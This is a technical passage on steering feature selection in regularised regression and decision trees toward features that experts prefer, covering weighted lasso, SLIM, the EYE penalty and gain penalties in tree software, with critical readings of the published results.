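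Correlation between features strengthens the effect of a lasso penalty, as it does for ridge. In the earlier example with a correlation of 0.95, a ridge penalty of λ = 0.0975 on BMI alone halved its weight. A lasso penalty with the same λ removes BMI completely, because the weight reaches zero once λ reaches b₁(1 − r²). With uncorrelated features, the lasso would need a λ of 1 to remove BMI.

If the two features are exact copies and both are penalized, the lasso puts all the weight on the one with the lower penalty factor, even if the factors are 1 and 1.01. Ridge splits the weight in inverse proportion to the factors, so if waist has a factor of 1 and BMI a factor of 3, waist gets three quarters of the weight and BMI one quarter. Even with low factors, the lasso tends to drop some features from a highly correlated group, so the weighted lasso may not suit a doctor who wants all the established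 risk factors in the model.

Factors from different papers are not always comparable. Wang and colleagues multiply each weight by its factor before squaring, so a ridge factor of 3 in their experiments works like a factor of 9 in glmnet.

### Why features need a common scale

Changing a feature's units changes its penalty, even though the feature carries the same information. The blood pressure model from the first section adds 0.4 units per centimetre of waist and 1.0 per point of BMI. If the clinic recorded waists in metres, the weight on waist would be 40 and every prediction would stay the same. But an unweighted lasso penalty on waist would rise from 0.4 to 40, while the penalty on BMI would stay at 1.0. A ridge penalty on waist would be 10,000 times as large. The change of units would make the penalty strongly favour BMI over waist, even if nobody intended that.

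Standardising, which means rescaling every feature to mean 0 and standard deviation 1, removes this problem. Both weights become 6, and the predictions no longer depend on whether someone measured in inches or metres, according to the documentation of ncvreg's *adaptive rescaling*. Larsson and Wallin (2025) show in *The Choice of Normalization Influences Shrinkage in Regularized Regression* that dividing a feature by s before fitting has exactly the same effect as a penalty factor of s in the lasso, or s² in ridge. Some analysts multiply a feature's column by 2 to reduce its penalty, but this has no effect in glmnet by default because the package standardises the columns before fitting.

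Even after standardising, the lasso penalises rare yes-or-no features more heavily than common ones. If a share q of patients have a diagnosis, its standard deviation is √(q − q²), which is 0.5 when half of them have it and about 0.1 when 1% do. If each diagnosis raises the outcome by 1 unit and λ is 0.1, the common one has a standardised weight of 0.5, which the lasso reduces to 0.4, or 0.8 units on the original scale. The rare one has a standardised weight of 0.0995, which is below λ, so the lasso drops it. For the lasso to keep it, a diagnosis that 1% of patients have needs an effect about five times as large as one that half of them have, so a penalty factor of ½ may not be enough to offset the difference.

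Larsson and Wallin show that the lasso treats common and rare features alike if the analyst divides each yes-or-no feature by its variance instead of its standard deviation. For ridge, the standard deviation is the right divisor. Either correction makes the estimates for rare features noisier. Comparing yes-or-no features with continuous ones also requires judging how large a change in, say, BMI is comparable to having a diagnosis. Larsson and Wallin use two standard deviations, but recommend relying on knowledge of the data where possible. The choice of scaling can greatly change the weights. On the triazines data set, the five features with the largest lasso weights after standardising all got a weight of zero when the researchers instead divided each feature by its largest absolute value.

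### SLIM: a preference stated as a number of patients

A penalty factor of 3 has no obvious meaning to a doctor. She may find it easier to say how many extra mistakes she would accept to use the feature she prefers, and one method lets her state her preference that way.

The method produces scoring systems, which doctors can add up by hand. CHADS₂, a score for stroke risk, gives one point each for heart failure, high blood pressure, diabetes and being 75 or older, and two points for an earlier stroke. A panel of experts chose those points. Ustun and Rudin (2015), in *Supersparse Linear Integer Models for Optimized Medical Scoring Systems*, present SLIM, which finds the points from data. It restricts the weights to whole numbers, for example from −10 to 10, and minimises

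share of training cases misclassified + Σ Cⱼ over the features used

Because SLIM's loss is the share of training cases it misclassifies, SLIM uses feature j only if doing so lowers that share by more than the feature's penalty, Cⱼ. A further, tiny penalty keeps the coefficients small without affecting accuracy. In Ustun and Rudin (2014), *Methods and Models for Interpretable Linear Classification*, a penalty of 0.025 per feature produced a two-feature breast tumour score that misclassified 3.4% of cases in cross-validation.

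To express a preference for feature j over feature k, the analyst sets

Cₖ = Cⱼ + δ

With δ = 0.02, feature k replaces feature j only if it adds more than two percentage points of training accuracy. Suppose there are 1,000 patients, and the penalties are 0.005 for waist circumference and 0.025 for BMI, equivalent to 5 and 25 misclassified patients. If the best score with waist misclassifies 200 patients, its total is 205. SLIM chooses a score with BMI instead if it misclassifies 179 patients or fewer, for a total of at most 204. At 180 the two scores tie, and above that SLIM keeps waist. This 20-patient margin applies only to replacing waist with BMI. For a score to include both, adding BMI must prevent more than 25 mistakes.

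Ustun and Rudin suggest a similar rule for missing data. If M of the N values of a feature are missing, the analyst fills them in with estimates and raises the feature's penalty by M/N. This rule would help the clinic manager, but it is very strict. If 300 of the 1,000 waist measurements were missing, waist would have to prevent more than 300 mistakes to enter the model. A score that makes only 200 mistakes without waist can never meet that condition, so the rule would effectively exclude waist.

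The 2% allowance applies to training accuracy, and the loss on new patients may be larger, partly by chance. Suppose the BMI score classifies 15 more of 1,000 training patients correctly than the waist score, so SLIM keeps waist, and the two scores disagree about 100 patients. The sampling error in the difference is about √100 = 10 patients, so BMI's real advantage could plausibly be between −5 and 35 patients per thousand, or up to 3.5 percentage points. Fitting both scores to the same patients adds more error, because each may partly fit noise.

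Ustun and Rudin do prove a limit on how far the error on new cases can exceed the training error. With probability at least 1 − p, the difference is at most

√((log of the number of possible models − log p) / 2N)

With 1,000 patients, p = 0.05, and 21 possible coefficients for each of ten features and a constant, the limit is 13.5 percentage points. Reducing it to two points would take about 46,000 patients. The real difference is usually much smaller than this worst-case limit, but the limit cannot guarantee an allowance of 2% in a study of ordinary size. It also assumes that the new patients come from the same population.

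Accuracy also doesn't measure how confident a prediction is. A model that predicts a 51% chance of disease for every patient who has it is as accurate on those patients as one that predicts 95%, but its log loss is 0.67 instead of 0.05. An analyst who needs good probabilities should therefore state the allowance in log loss and measure it on held-out data.

### Credible models and the EYE penalty

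Doctors more often have a list of established risk factors than a preference between two features. Wang and colleagues designed a penalty for such lists. They call a linear model credible if it meets two conditions:

- Structure: within any group of correlated features that predict the outcome, the listed features share the weight, and few or none of the unlisted ones have any.
- Performance: the model predicts about as well as linear models fitted with other penalties.

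An obvious way to get this structure is to combine the two standard penalties. A squared penalty on the listed features spreads weight among them, and an absolute penalty on the unlisted ones sets many of those weights to zero:

(1 − β) × (sum of squared listed weights) + 2β × (sum of absolute unlisted weights)

where β, between 0 and 1, sets the balance. Unfortunately, this can favour the wrong feature. Take a listed feature and an unlisted exact copy of it, so that only the sum of their weights affects the predictions, and let β be 0.5. Each further unit of listed weight costs more than the one before, while unlisted weight always costs the same. Up to a listed weight of β/(1 − β) = 1, the listed feature is cheaper. Beyond that, all additional weight goes to the unlisted copy. If the data call for a total weight of 0.8, the listed feature gets all of it. If they call for a total of 3, the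 listed feature gets 1 and the copy gets 2.

The total weight depends on factors unrelated to the preference, such as λ and the units of the outcome. Wang and colleagues confirmed the problem using 100 data points and two identical features. For β below 0.8, some values of λ gave more weight to the unlisted copy. Above 0.8, the listed feature got more weight, but the model became less accurate when λ was large.

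Their solution is the EYE penalty, short for "expert yielded estimates":

EYE = U + √(U² + K²)

U is the sum of the absolute unlisted weights, and K is the square root of the sum of the squared listed weights. A listed weight of 1 alone gives a penalty of 1, and an unlisted weight of 1 alone gives 2. Splitting the weight evenly between the two gives 0.5 + √0.5 = 1.21.

On a graph with the listed weight on the horizontal axis and the unlisted weight on the vertical axis, a curve can be drawn through all the pairs that have the same penalty. If the features are copies, the pairs with equal loss lie on straight lines with a slope of −1, and the best pair is the point where one of these lines touches the penalty curve. Under the naive penalty, the curve's shape changes with its size, so the point of contact can move towards the unlisted feature. Wang and colleagues took the one curve that meets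 the horizontal axis at a slope of −1 and enlarged or shrank it to get all the others. The line then always touches the curve on the horizontal axis, where the unlisted weight is zero. Doubling all the weights now doubles the penalty, and the formula no longer contains β.

Wang and colleagues prove that when two features are exact copies and only one is on the list, EYE gives the unlisted copy a weight of exactly zero. If both are listed, they get equal weights. If neither is listed, EYE, like the ordinary lasso, does not determine how the weight is split between them. The proof also covers listed features that are strongly but not perfectly correlated. The closer their correlation is to 1, the closer their weights must be.

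They chose the slope of −1 so that the penalty would do little more than break ties. This works for a single listed feature. When no unlisted feature has any weight, adding a little weight to the listed feature raises the penalty as much as adding it to an unlisted one. But if n listed features have equal weights, increasing one of them raises the penalty at a rate of at most 1/√n, while the rate for an unlisted feature is at least 1. The ratio is at least 4 with 16 listed features and at least 16 with 264. A doctor who adds features to her list therefore also strengthens the preference for those already on it.

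### Tests on synthetic data and patients

In the synthetic tests, Wang and colleagues scored how closely the pattern of weights in each group of correlated features matched the expert list, with zero being a perfect match. One test used ten groups of 30 features, half of them listed, with correlations from 0 to 0.9 within the groups. EYE matched the list best. As the correlation increased, its lead grew and the ordinary lasso got worse. Another test used groups of ten identical features and varied how many were on the list, from none to all ten. EYE again did best or tied.

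The largest synthetic test averaged results over 100 runs, each with 5,000 cases and a correlation of 0.95 within groups. EYE scored best at 0.44, followed by the weighted lasso at 0.93, weighted ridge at 1.44 and the ordinary lasso at 2.48. All four had an AUC of about 0.90. EYE scored best partly because the score favors the pattern that EYE was designed to produce.

The patient data are a harder test. One task was to predict which hospital patients would catch *Clostridium difficile*, a gut infection. The data covered 143,602 adult stays at a large American hospital, about 1% of which led to an infection. The models updated each patient's risk daily using the 4,739 yes-or-no features mentioned earlier, 264 of which were known risk factors. Wang and colleagues trained the models on five years of data and tested them on the most recent year.

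The other task was to predict which patients would die in hospital, using data from their first 48 hours of intensive care. The dataset had 4,000 patients, a quarter of them held out for testing, and 130 features. The expert list contained age and the 15 measurements in an established severity score.

The table gives the AUC and the average precision. Average precision is high when the listed features have the largest weights, and it equals 1 when they all rank above the rest.

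| Method | Infection: AUC | Infection: average precision | Death: AUC | Death: average precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EYE | 0.753 | 0.204 | 0.815 | 0.671 |
| Weighted lasso | 0.764 | 0.033 | 0.810 | 0.300 |
| Weighted ridge | 0.768 | 0.031 | 0.810 | 0.209 |
| Ordinary lasso | 0.760 | 0.032 | 0.823 | 0.131 |
| Elastic net (lasso and ridge combined) | 0.754 | 0.031 | 0.818 | 0.153 |
| EYE with a shuffled list | 0.748 | 0.031 | 0.792 | 0.589 |
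| Listed features only | 0.598 | 1 | 0.754 | 1 |

EYE ranked the known risk factors much higher than any other penalty that could use all the features did. Its AUC was 0.007 below the ordinary lasso's on infections and 0.008 below on deaths. On infections, its model was also the simplest except for the one restricted to the known risk factors, with 98% of its weights near zero, compared with 86% for the lasso.

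Without steering, the ordinary lasso ranked the known risk factors no better than a random ordering would on either task, where random average precision is about 0.06 for infections and 0.15 for deaths. Much of the expert list may have had little unique signal in these data, or the lasso may have chosen substitutes that were not on the list. The table's results are consistent with both explanations.

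The comparison with the weighted lasso is not entirely fair, because Wang and colleagues only tried penalties on unlisted features that were one to three times those on listed features. EYE's effective ratio for a typical listed feature is at least 4 in the death task and at least 16 in the infection task, where its lead was greatest. A weighted lasso with a ratio of 10 or 20 might have closed much of the gap, though it would still tend to drop some listed features that are highly correlated with each other.

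### Does EYE discard a wrong list?

Wang and colleagues say that a credible model drops the experts' features if those features are irrelevant to the outcome, and that EYE does not worsen performance when the expert is wrong, but their evidence supports a weaker claim.

The paper's formula for uncorrelated features shows that EYE cannot drop one listed feature while keeping the others. It sets small unlisted weights to zero, but multiplies every listed weight by the same factor, between 0 and 1. Because of noise, a listed feature with no signal will still have a small nonzero weight in the ordinary fit, and EYE shrinks that weight without removing it.

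The synthetic test of expert mistakes covers only mild ones. In each group of correlated features, the simulation drew a total weight at random and, if the group contained any listed features, divided the weight among those only. The expert could therefore be wrong only by listing features from a group that hardly mattered, and only about 8% of groups had a total weight between −0.1 and 0.1. The test leaves out the mistake of listing the wrong one of two correlated features, which a doctor choosing between waist and BMI might make. If the two are exact copies in the training data, EYE gives all the weight to the listed one, even if it is the wrong one.

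The shuffled lists in the table, in which Wang and colleagues replaced the expert list with random features, are a better test. The results were mixed. On infections, average precision fell to 0.031 and the AUC barely changed, so EYE largely ignored the bad list. On deaths, average precision was still 0.589, close to the 0.671 for the real list, so EYE can follow an arbitrary list almost as closely as a real one. The AUC fell to 0.792, though with only 1,000 test patients, part of that fall could be chance. Wang and colleagues suspect that EYE followed the random list on deaths because the listed and unlisted features were so highly correlated that the data supported either set. This is plausible because 111 of the 130 features were the minimum, mean or maximum of the same 37 measurements.

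The experts' list can thus be wrong without much loss of accuracy, and in that case neither the AUC nor the model's agreement with the list will reveal the mistake. That agreement is weak evidence that the experts are right, because the penalty is designed to produce it.

### When an unlisted feature is misleading

Some people list trusted features, hoping the model will rely less on misleading ones, even unidentified ones. Hong, Papanikolaou and Parbhoo (2025) tested this in *Do Regularization Methods for Shortcut Mitigation Work As Intended?* They used two listed features, two genuine but unlisted ones, and a misleading feature that was correlated with the others only in the training data. They applied lasso and ridge penalties only to the unlisted features, and also tried EYE.

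All the penalties worked when the misleading feature was correlated only with the listed features. When it was also correlated with the genuine unlisted features, lasso, ridge and EYE all made the model depend on it more.

A small example shows why the lasso can select a misleading feature over genuine ones. Suppose the outcome is A + B, where A and B are uncorrelated, genuine features with standard deviation 1. The misleading feature is S = (A + B)/√2, also with standard deviation 1. Using A and B requires two weights of 1, for a lasso penalty of 2. Using S alone gives the same training predictions with one weight of 1.41, for a penalty of 1.41, so the lasso puts all the weight on S. Raising the penalty factor on S above 1.41 makes the lasso use A and B instead, but the analyst has to know that S is misleading.

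Ridge can fail as well. Suppose the outcome depends only on A, with a weight of 1, and S has a correlation of 0.8 with A. Ordinary least squares gives S no weight. Ridge with λ = 0.5 on both features gives A a weight of 0.53 and S a weight of 0.25, because splitting the weight reduces the sum of squared weights. Penalising S alone would have left its weight at zero. Hong and colleagues state that ridge never increases the weight on a misleading feature, but this example and their own experiments contradict that. They also argue that standardising makes the lasso safe, but this is not true in general, since the lasso example fails even though all its features have the same standard deviation.

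The only method that succeeded in all the researchers' synthetic tests was a weighted ridge in which each feature's penalty factor is 1 divided by its estimated causal effect. But the researchers set these effects by hand, at 0.001 for the misleading feature and 1 for the others, so the misleading feature's penalty was 1,000 times as large. The result shows that a heavy penalty works when the misleading feature is already known, but not that the effects could have been estimated that well from the training data.

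*Learning Concept Credible Models for Mitigating Shortcuts*, by Wang, Jabbour and colleagues, later extended the idea of credible models to data with misleading features. It assumes that the listed concepts are free of the misleading information, which someone would have to establish separately.

### Choosing a penalty

A modeller can reduce reliance on one or two named features by penalising only those features and leaving their trusted substitutes unpenalised, so that weight can move to the substitutes. Ridge suits a doctor who wants the model to rely less on BMI, while the lasso suits one who would like to stop collecting it. SLIM is the natural choice if doctors will add up the score by hand and can say how many extra mistakes they would accept to satisfy a preference, although its search over whole-number weights takes much more computation than fitting a lasso.

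EYE is a reasonable option for a long list of correlated risk factors that should all appear in the model. It has only λ to tune, but the analyst therefore cannot set the strength of the preference separately. A weighted elastic net with low penalty factors for listed features and high ones for the rest can have a similar effect, and the analyst can try a wide range of ratios. It makes sense to run one for comparison before attributing an improvement to EYE.

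Someone with a ranking of features instead of a list can turn the ranks into penalty factors. *A Stable Lasso* (2025) uses the factor 1 − r⁻ᶜ for the feature with rank r. With c = 1, the top feature has a factor of 0, so it isn't penalized, while the second has a factor of 0.5 and the tenth has 0.9. The ranks in that paper come from the data, but the same formula could be applied to a person's ranking. According to the paper, whether the weighting improves feature selection depends on how good the weights are.

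Several methods from 2026 try to limit the harm from bad advice about which features matter. *LLM Sparsity Prior for Robust Feature Selection* (2026) does this for weights supplied by a language model. *Adaptive Multi-Prior Lasso for High-Dimensional Generalized Linear Models* (Xu, Liang and colleagues, 2026) handles several lists of features of unknown quality, such as the genes that different studies have linked to a cancer. The method first fits one model per list, leaving the listed features unpenalised. It then fits a final model to the outcomes while pulling its predictions towards those of the list models. Each list's share of the influence is proportional to exp(−cD), where D is the distance between its model's predictions and the final model's, and the constant c depends on two tuning settings. Lists that conflict with the data therefore lose influence.

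Xu and colleagues simulated 400 cases with 1,000 features, 20 of which mattered. Each of two lists contained ten of those 20 and the same ten irrelevant features. Their method gave the lists nearly equal shares and reached a prediction error of 1.002, compared with 1.020 for the better list alone and 1.079 for an ordinary lasso. It also reduced the number of irrelevant features in the model from 12 to 7, although both lists included the same wrong ones.

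This kind of protection works against features that do not predict the outcome in the training data. Misleading features do predict it, so a list that recommends one will look reliable and may gain influence. An analyst who suspects a feature should penalise it specifically and test the model on data from the place where people will use it.

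## Steering decision trees and feature shortlists

Steering a decision tree means changing how the algorithm chooses its splits, because a tree has no weights for a penalty to shrink. At each node, the algorithm computes how much each possible split would lower the loss, called the split's gain, and chooses the split with the largest gain. The simplest way to discourage a feature is to multiply the gains of splits on that feature by a number below 1 before the algorithm compares them.

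Suppose the best question about BMI has a gain of 0.30 and the best question about waist circumference has a gain of 0.28. An ordinary tree splits on BMI. With a multiplier of 0.9, BMI's adjusted gain is 0.27, so the tree splits on waist circumference instead. If BMI's gain were 0.40, its adjusted gain would be 0.36, and the tree would still split on BMI.

With a multiplier of 0.9, a split loses at most a tenth of the best available gain at its node, because a substitute with less than 90% of that gain is not chosen. This limit doesn't apply to the whole tree. The algorithm chooses each split without considering later ones, so a different first split can lead to better or worse splits further down.

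Steering a decision tree, unlike steering a linear model, does not require standardised features. A split depends only on the order of a feature's values, so recording waists in metres instead of centimetres does not change the gain from any split.

### Why importance can jump

In the example, lowering BMI's multiplier from 1 to 0.94 has no effect. At 0.93 the split switches to waist, BMI's total gain drops by 0.30 at once, and the splits below may change too. Someone steering a single tree may therefore see no change over several settings and then a much larger one than they wanted. A ridge penalty would have moved the weight gradually.

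A random forest smooths out these jumps because it averages many trees, each grown on a random resample of the cases, and the gains differ a little between resamples. If the difference between the two adjusted gains is normally distributed across trees with a standard deviation of 0.03, BMI is used for the split in about 75% of trees without a multiplier, 37% with a multiplier of 0.9, and 9% with 0.8.

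Forests also consider only a random subset of the features at each node, which can weaken a preference. With 100 features and ten candidates per node, waist is a candidate at only 9% of the nodes where BMI is one. At the other 91%, penalising BMI cannot move the split to waist. Increasing the number of candidates makes it more likely that the preferred substitute is among them.

### Penalising only new features

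Most research on gain penalties aims to find a short list of features, without favoring particular ones. Deng and Runger (2012), in *Feature Selection via Regularized Trees*, multiply the gain of every feature the model has not yet used by the same number λ, between 0 and 1. Features already in the model keep their full gain. A smaller λ means a stronger penalty, which is the opposite of how the steering strength in earlier sections works.

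Their regularised random forest carries the list of used features from one tree to the next, so a feature that has entered any tree is not penalised in any later split. This suits the clinic manager, because once the model needs a patient's waist measurement for one split, it can use it in others without any further measurement.

It suits the doctor badly because the penalty on BMI disappears once any tree uses it. Even if the penalty is so strong that each new tree has only a 1% chance of using BMI for the first time, the chance that BMI stays out of all 500 trees in a forest is below 1%.

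That first use may be due to chance. *Gene Selection With Guided Regularized Random Forest* (Deng and Runger, 2012) proves that a node with ten cases and two classes allows at most 29 different values of the gain. With 1,000 genes, at least 971 must share their gain with another gene, and the algorithm picks at random among those tied for the best. To break ties sensibly, Deng and Runger first fit an ordinary forest, then give each feature its own multiplier based on its importance in that forest.

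Wundervald, Parnell and Domijan (2020), in *Generalizing Gain Penalization for Feature Selection in Tree-based Models*, write the multiplier for feature i in a general form:

λᵢ = (1 − γ)λ₀ + γg(xᵢ)

Here λ₀ is a baseline multiplier for all features, g(xᵢ) is a score for feature i, and γ sets the weight given to that score. Suppose λ₀ is 0.8, γ is 0.5, and a doctor scores waist at 1 and BMI at 0.2. The multipliers are then 0.9 and 0.5, so while both features are new, BMI needs more than 1.8 times waist's gain to be chosen for a split. An optional setting raises the multiplier to the power of the node's depth, so a multiplier of 0.8 becomes 0.33 at depth five. This makes it hard for new features to enter near the bottom of a tree, where nodes are small.

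Wundervald and colleagues say that g can include outside information, much like a prior in Bayesian statistics. But all the scores they tested came from the data: a feature's correlation or mutual information with the outcome, or its importance in an earlier model. These scores favour features that predict well. A doctor's scores may favour features that predict less well, so using them could reduce accuracy more than the experiments suggest.

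### Results on simulated and genetic data

Wundervald and colleagues simulated ten data sets with 1,000 cases and 250 features, 45 of which were meant to be redundant because they were correlated with another feature. An ordinary forest used all 250 features and had a typical test error of 0.46 to 0.51 standard deviations of the outcome, depending on the number of candidate features per split. The penalised forests used only 19% to 33% of the redundant features. Their average error was 0.48 to 0.49 with a baseline multiplier of 0.9, and slightly higher, at 0.50 to 0.52, with the harsher baseline of 0.1.

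Gene data are a harder test because they have thousands of features and few patients. Deng (2013), in *Guided Random Forest in the RRF Package*, used ten such data sets, with 38 to 102 cases each, to compare two ways of applying the multipliers. The guided regularised forest exempts genes already in use from the multiplier. The guided random forest applies each gene's multiplier at every split, so the trees can grow independently. Deng then fitted an ordinary forest to the genes each method selected.

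The table shows the test error for six of the data sets, averaged over 100 random splits into training and test cases. The gene counts for the guided regularised forest come from Deng and Runger, who used the same settings.

| Data set | Error with all genes | Guided regularised forest: error | Genes kept | Guided random forest: error | Genes kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brain | 17.8% | 21.6% | 22 | 14.4% | 397 |
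| NCI (eight classes) | 31.9% | 38.2% | 63 | 31.3% | 444 |
| Lymphoma | 0.7% | 6.8% | 5 | 0.7% | 295 |
| Leukaemia | 6.1% | 8.8% | 6 | 4.4% | 228 |
| Prostate | 10.8% | 8.7% | 18 | 8.6% | 414 |
| Breast (two classes) | 36.8% | 34.6% | 59 | 34.8% | 385 |

The guided regularised forest raised the error on the first four data sets and lowered it on the last two. The guided random forest did not raise it on any of the six, even though it gave the importance scores full weight (γ = 1, compared with 0.1). The errors probably rose because a few dozen genes or fewer were too few, not because multipliers are harmful in themselves.

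Wundervald and colleagues tested their own method on the same ten data sets. With mutual information as the score, the error rose from 8.0% to 13.3% on the brain data and from 30.8% to 43.8% on the NCI data. With importance in an earlier forest as the score, the error fell from 25.6% to 17.8% on the two-class breast data. These figures are less reliable than Deng's because Wundervald and colleagues kept only the best of 50 random splits for each method. Their ordinary forest made no mistakes on the leukaemia data, where Deng's average error was 6.1%. The test sets are also tiny. The brain test set, a third of the data, has 14 patients, so one more mistake adds seven percentage points to the error.

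### Does an important feature overcome its penalty?

Wundervald and colleagues argue that mistakenly penalising an important feature does no lasting harm, because its gain on the training data will still be high enough for the model to select it.

The formula guarantees less than that, because the choice at each node depends on how the penalized feature's gain compares with that of its best substitute. With a multiplier of 0.5, a feature with a gain of 0.40 scores only 0.20, so the tree splits on an unpenalized feature with a gain of 0.21 instead and gets barely half the gain it could have. A feature that matters only in combination with another, as in the exclusive-or example, has no gain at the first split, so it can't overcome the penalty there.

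The tree may still split on the feature further down, but then the steering may have achieved nothing. Suppose a yes-or-no feature A is present in half of all cases and always equals the outcome, and a second feature B agrees with A in 90% of cases. A common loss for trees is the Gini impurity, 2p(1 − p), where p is the share of positive cases in a node. Splitting on A first gives a gain, or reduction in impurity, of 0.50, while splitting on B first gives 0.32.

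A multiplier of 0.5 lowers A's gain to 0.25, so the tree splits on B first. Within each branch, B is constant and offers no further gain, while A still has an adjusted gain of 0.09. The tree therefore splits on A next despite its penalty, as Wundervald and colleagues expect, and predicts every case correctly. The predictions still depend entirely on A, as they did before steering, although A's total gain has fallen from 0.50 to 0.18. Anyone who looked only at total gain would wrongly conclude that the model now relied mainly on B.

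If the analyst had limited the tree to one split, it would not have used A and would have misclassified 10% of cases. Whether a tree uses a feature therefore depends on the feature's importance, its substitutes and the tree's depth.

### Subtracting a penalty from the gain

Subtracting a fixed penalty from a feature's gain can keep the feature out of a deep tree. If the penalty on A is 0.2, its adjusted gain at the first split is 0.30, and the tree splits on B. In the branches, A's gain of 0.18 is smaller than the penalty, so the tree stops splitting. The model no longer relies on A and misclassifies 10% of cases. A subtracted penalty has the most effect near the bottom of a tree, where gains are small, while a multiplier reduces every gain by the same proportion.

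Goldstein and Buja (2013), in *Penalized Split Criteria for Interpretable Trees*, subtract penalties from the gains of candidate splits to make trees easier to read. They start from a remark by the developers of CART, the standard tree algorithm, that the choice between splits with nearly equal gains is "almost random". If so, choosing the more readable split should lose little accuracy. One of their penalties subtracts k from the gain of any feature that is new to that branch of the tree. Another also favours the features used most recently in the branch. The analyst chooses the largest k that keeps the training loss within 10% of the unpenalised tree's, which is the same kind of tolerance that defines a Rashomon set.

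For CART regression trees on ten data sets, the penalties changed the average error on held-out cases by −1.7% to +5.0%. On red wine data, the ordinary tree used up to six features in a single branch. The tree with the recency penalty used only alcohol and sulphates, and the average error rose by 1.8%.

Classification results were similar, except on a digit recognition data set, where the recency penalty raised the error of CART trees from 31% to 55%. Goldstein and Buja say only that one classification result worsened by more than 10%. The average k in that case was 0.01, the smallest value they tried, so even their weakest penalty may have been too strong, and a search over penalties should always include zero.

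Their penalties do not single out any feature in advance. A doctor could use the same formula with a k for BMI alone, but the experiments do not show how much accuracy that would lose.

### Preferences that came from people

Zhao and colleagues add a penalty based on users' feature rankings to the tree's objective. The resulting trees used undesirable features less and had comparable accuracy. A ranking is easy to give, but it shows only that a user prefers waist to BMI, not how much accuracy she would give up for it, so someone still has to choose the strength of the penalty.

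A much earlier method rewards features instead. In *Learning Parse and Translation Decisions From Examples With Rich Context*, a 1997 thesis on machine translation, a supervisor could mark the features relevant to a particular training example, and the algorithm then raised those features' gain ratio, an adjusted form of gain. The supervisor did this for only 702 of 11,822 examples. The thesis describes the option as partly a remnant of an earlier approach in which people picked out all the relevant features by hand.

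Rewards are safer in trees than in linear models. Multiplying a preferred feature's gain by 1.1 can at worst replace the best split with one that has 91% of its gain. Each leaf's prediction is still an average of real outcomes, so it cannot grow without limit as a linear model's weights did under a squared reward.

### Settings that scale gain and settings that change sampling

Several settings in popular software look like feature preferences, but some change a feature's gain while others only change how often the algorithm considers the feature. The table covers ranger, an R package for random forests, and two packages for boosted trees, LightGBM and XGBoost. Boosting grows trees one after another, each correcting the errors of those before it.

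| Package and setting | What it changes | After the feature's first use |
|---|---|---|
| LightGBM: `feature_contri` | Multiplies the feature's gain | Still applies |
| LightGBM: `cegb_penalty_feature_coupled` | Adds a penalty for using the feature | No further penalty |
| ranger: `regularization.factor` | Multiplies the feature's gain | No longer applies |
| ranger: `split.select.weights` | Chance that a split considers the feature | Still applies |
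| XGBoost: `feature_weights` | Chance that column sampling selects the feature | Still applies |

`feature_contri` is the closest match for a doctor who wants the whole model to rely less on BMI. `cegb_penalty_feature_coupled`, which applies once per forest, suits the manager who is concerned about collecting a measurement at all. LightGBM has a related setting that applies a penalty for each data point, which makes more sense when a clinic would measure only the patients whose predictions require it. Because ranger exempts features already used from its penalty, all the trees must share one list of those features, so the package cannot grow trees in parallel.

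XGBoost's `feature_weights` setting controls how likely each feature is to be drawn during column sampling, which limits each tree, level or node to a random subset of the features. In the XGBoost forum thread *Feature_weights does not work as expected*, a user asked whether the setting resembled glmnet's penalty factors and was told "No not at all." The weights have no effect unless the user also turns on column sampling, so XGBoost's *Demo for using feature weight to change column sampling* sets the share of features available at each node to 0.2.

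Changing the sampling can lose more accuracy than scaling the gain. Suppose BMI has a gain of 0.40 and waist 0.28. Multiplying BMI's gain by 0.9 gives 0.36, so the tree still splits on BMI. If sampling leaves BMI out of half the nodes, each of those nodes loses 0.12 of gain. Sampling doesn't depend on how good the substitute is, so it removes a feature with a lot of unique signal as often as one with none. And where sampling does include BMI, the tree chooses it over waist even if its gain is only slightly higher.

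LightGBM can also enforce two stronger preferences. Its monotone constraints produce the required response shapes described in the first section. Another setting forces chosen splits at the top of every tree, so an analyst could make each tree begin with waist. LightGBM skips a forced split that would reduce the gain.

### Shortlisting by data, then choosing by preference

An analyst can also apply a preference before fitting any model, by using the data to shortlist useful features and then keeping the ones that people prefer. This works with any kind of model and needs no special software.

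Rossberg, Kleinberg and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Explanations*, tried this with a preference for features that people understand. They had people rate how well they understood each feature, using their own questionnaire, the Feature Understandability Scale. The study used two public data sets, one for predicting which customers leave a phone company and one for predicting whether a person smokes from measurements such as blood tests. The researchers removed incomplete and very fast responses, which left 54 of 163 and an average of 13.5 ratings per feature.

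For each model, a standard selection method picked the ten most useful features, and the researchers kept the five rated most understandable. They compared the resulting model with one that used the five most useful features regardless of rating. The table shows balanced accuracy (the average of the accuracies on the two classes) and the change in accuracy measured by cross-validation on the training data.

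| Data and model | Five most useful | Five most understandable of ten | Change on test data (points) | Change in cross-validation (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Customers, decision tree | 74.56% | 73.08% | −1.48 | −2.07 |
| Customers, random forest | 75.05% | 75.26% | +0.21 | −1.14 |
| Smoking, decision tree | 76.05% | 75.57% | −0.48 | −0.28 |
| Smoking, random forest | 75.70% | 75.49% | −0.21 | 0.00 |

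The losses are small, but the test results come from a single random split of each data set. Rossberg and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot tell whether the differences are statistically significant. The one apparent gain is probably chance, since the same forest did 1.14 points worse in cross-validation. The comparison also does not measure any accuracy lost by restricting both models to five features.

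The choice of features helps explain why the losses were small. The customer forest lost tenure (how long a customer has been with the company) but kept monthly charges and total charges. Dividing total charges by monthly charges gives a rough estimate of tenure, so the forest could still get much of the same information. The customer decision tree also lost tenure but had neither charge feature, and its accuracy fell the most. On the smoking data, both models replaced triglycerides and two liver enzymes with waist circumference, fasting blood sugar and LDL cholesterol, and kept age and gender.

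The ratings are noisy. If the ratings of a feature have a standard deviation of 1 point, the average of 13.5 ratings has a standard error of about 0.27. On the customer data, the features' average ratings spanned only 1.2 points on the five-point scale. Some results also look odd. For example, hearing in the left ear was rated the least understandable feature in the smoking data, and Rossberg and colleagues suspect that people were unfamiliar with how it was measured. The participants came from the researchers' own networks and those of their contacts, not specifically from the people who would read the explanations.

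Steering improved the average rating of the chosen features by 0.30 to 0.36 points. Some improvement was inevitable because the researchers selected features by those same ratings, and selecting on noisy ratings exaggerates the improvement. Rossberg and colleagues considered the resulting explanations more understandable "at face value", but no users judged them. In one explanation for a customer, the contract category was described as not "Month-to-month" and not "One year", which may confuse even a reader who understands contracts. The software had turned each category into a separate yes-or-no feature, and all of them had the rating for "contract". As a result, two of the five features in each steered customer model were contract categories.

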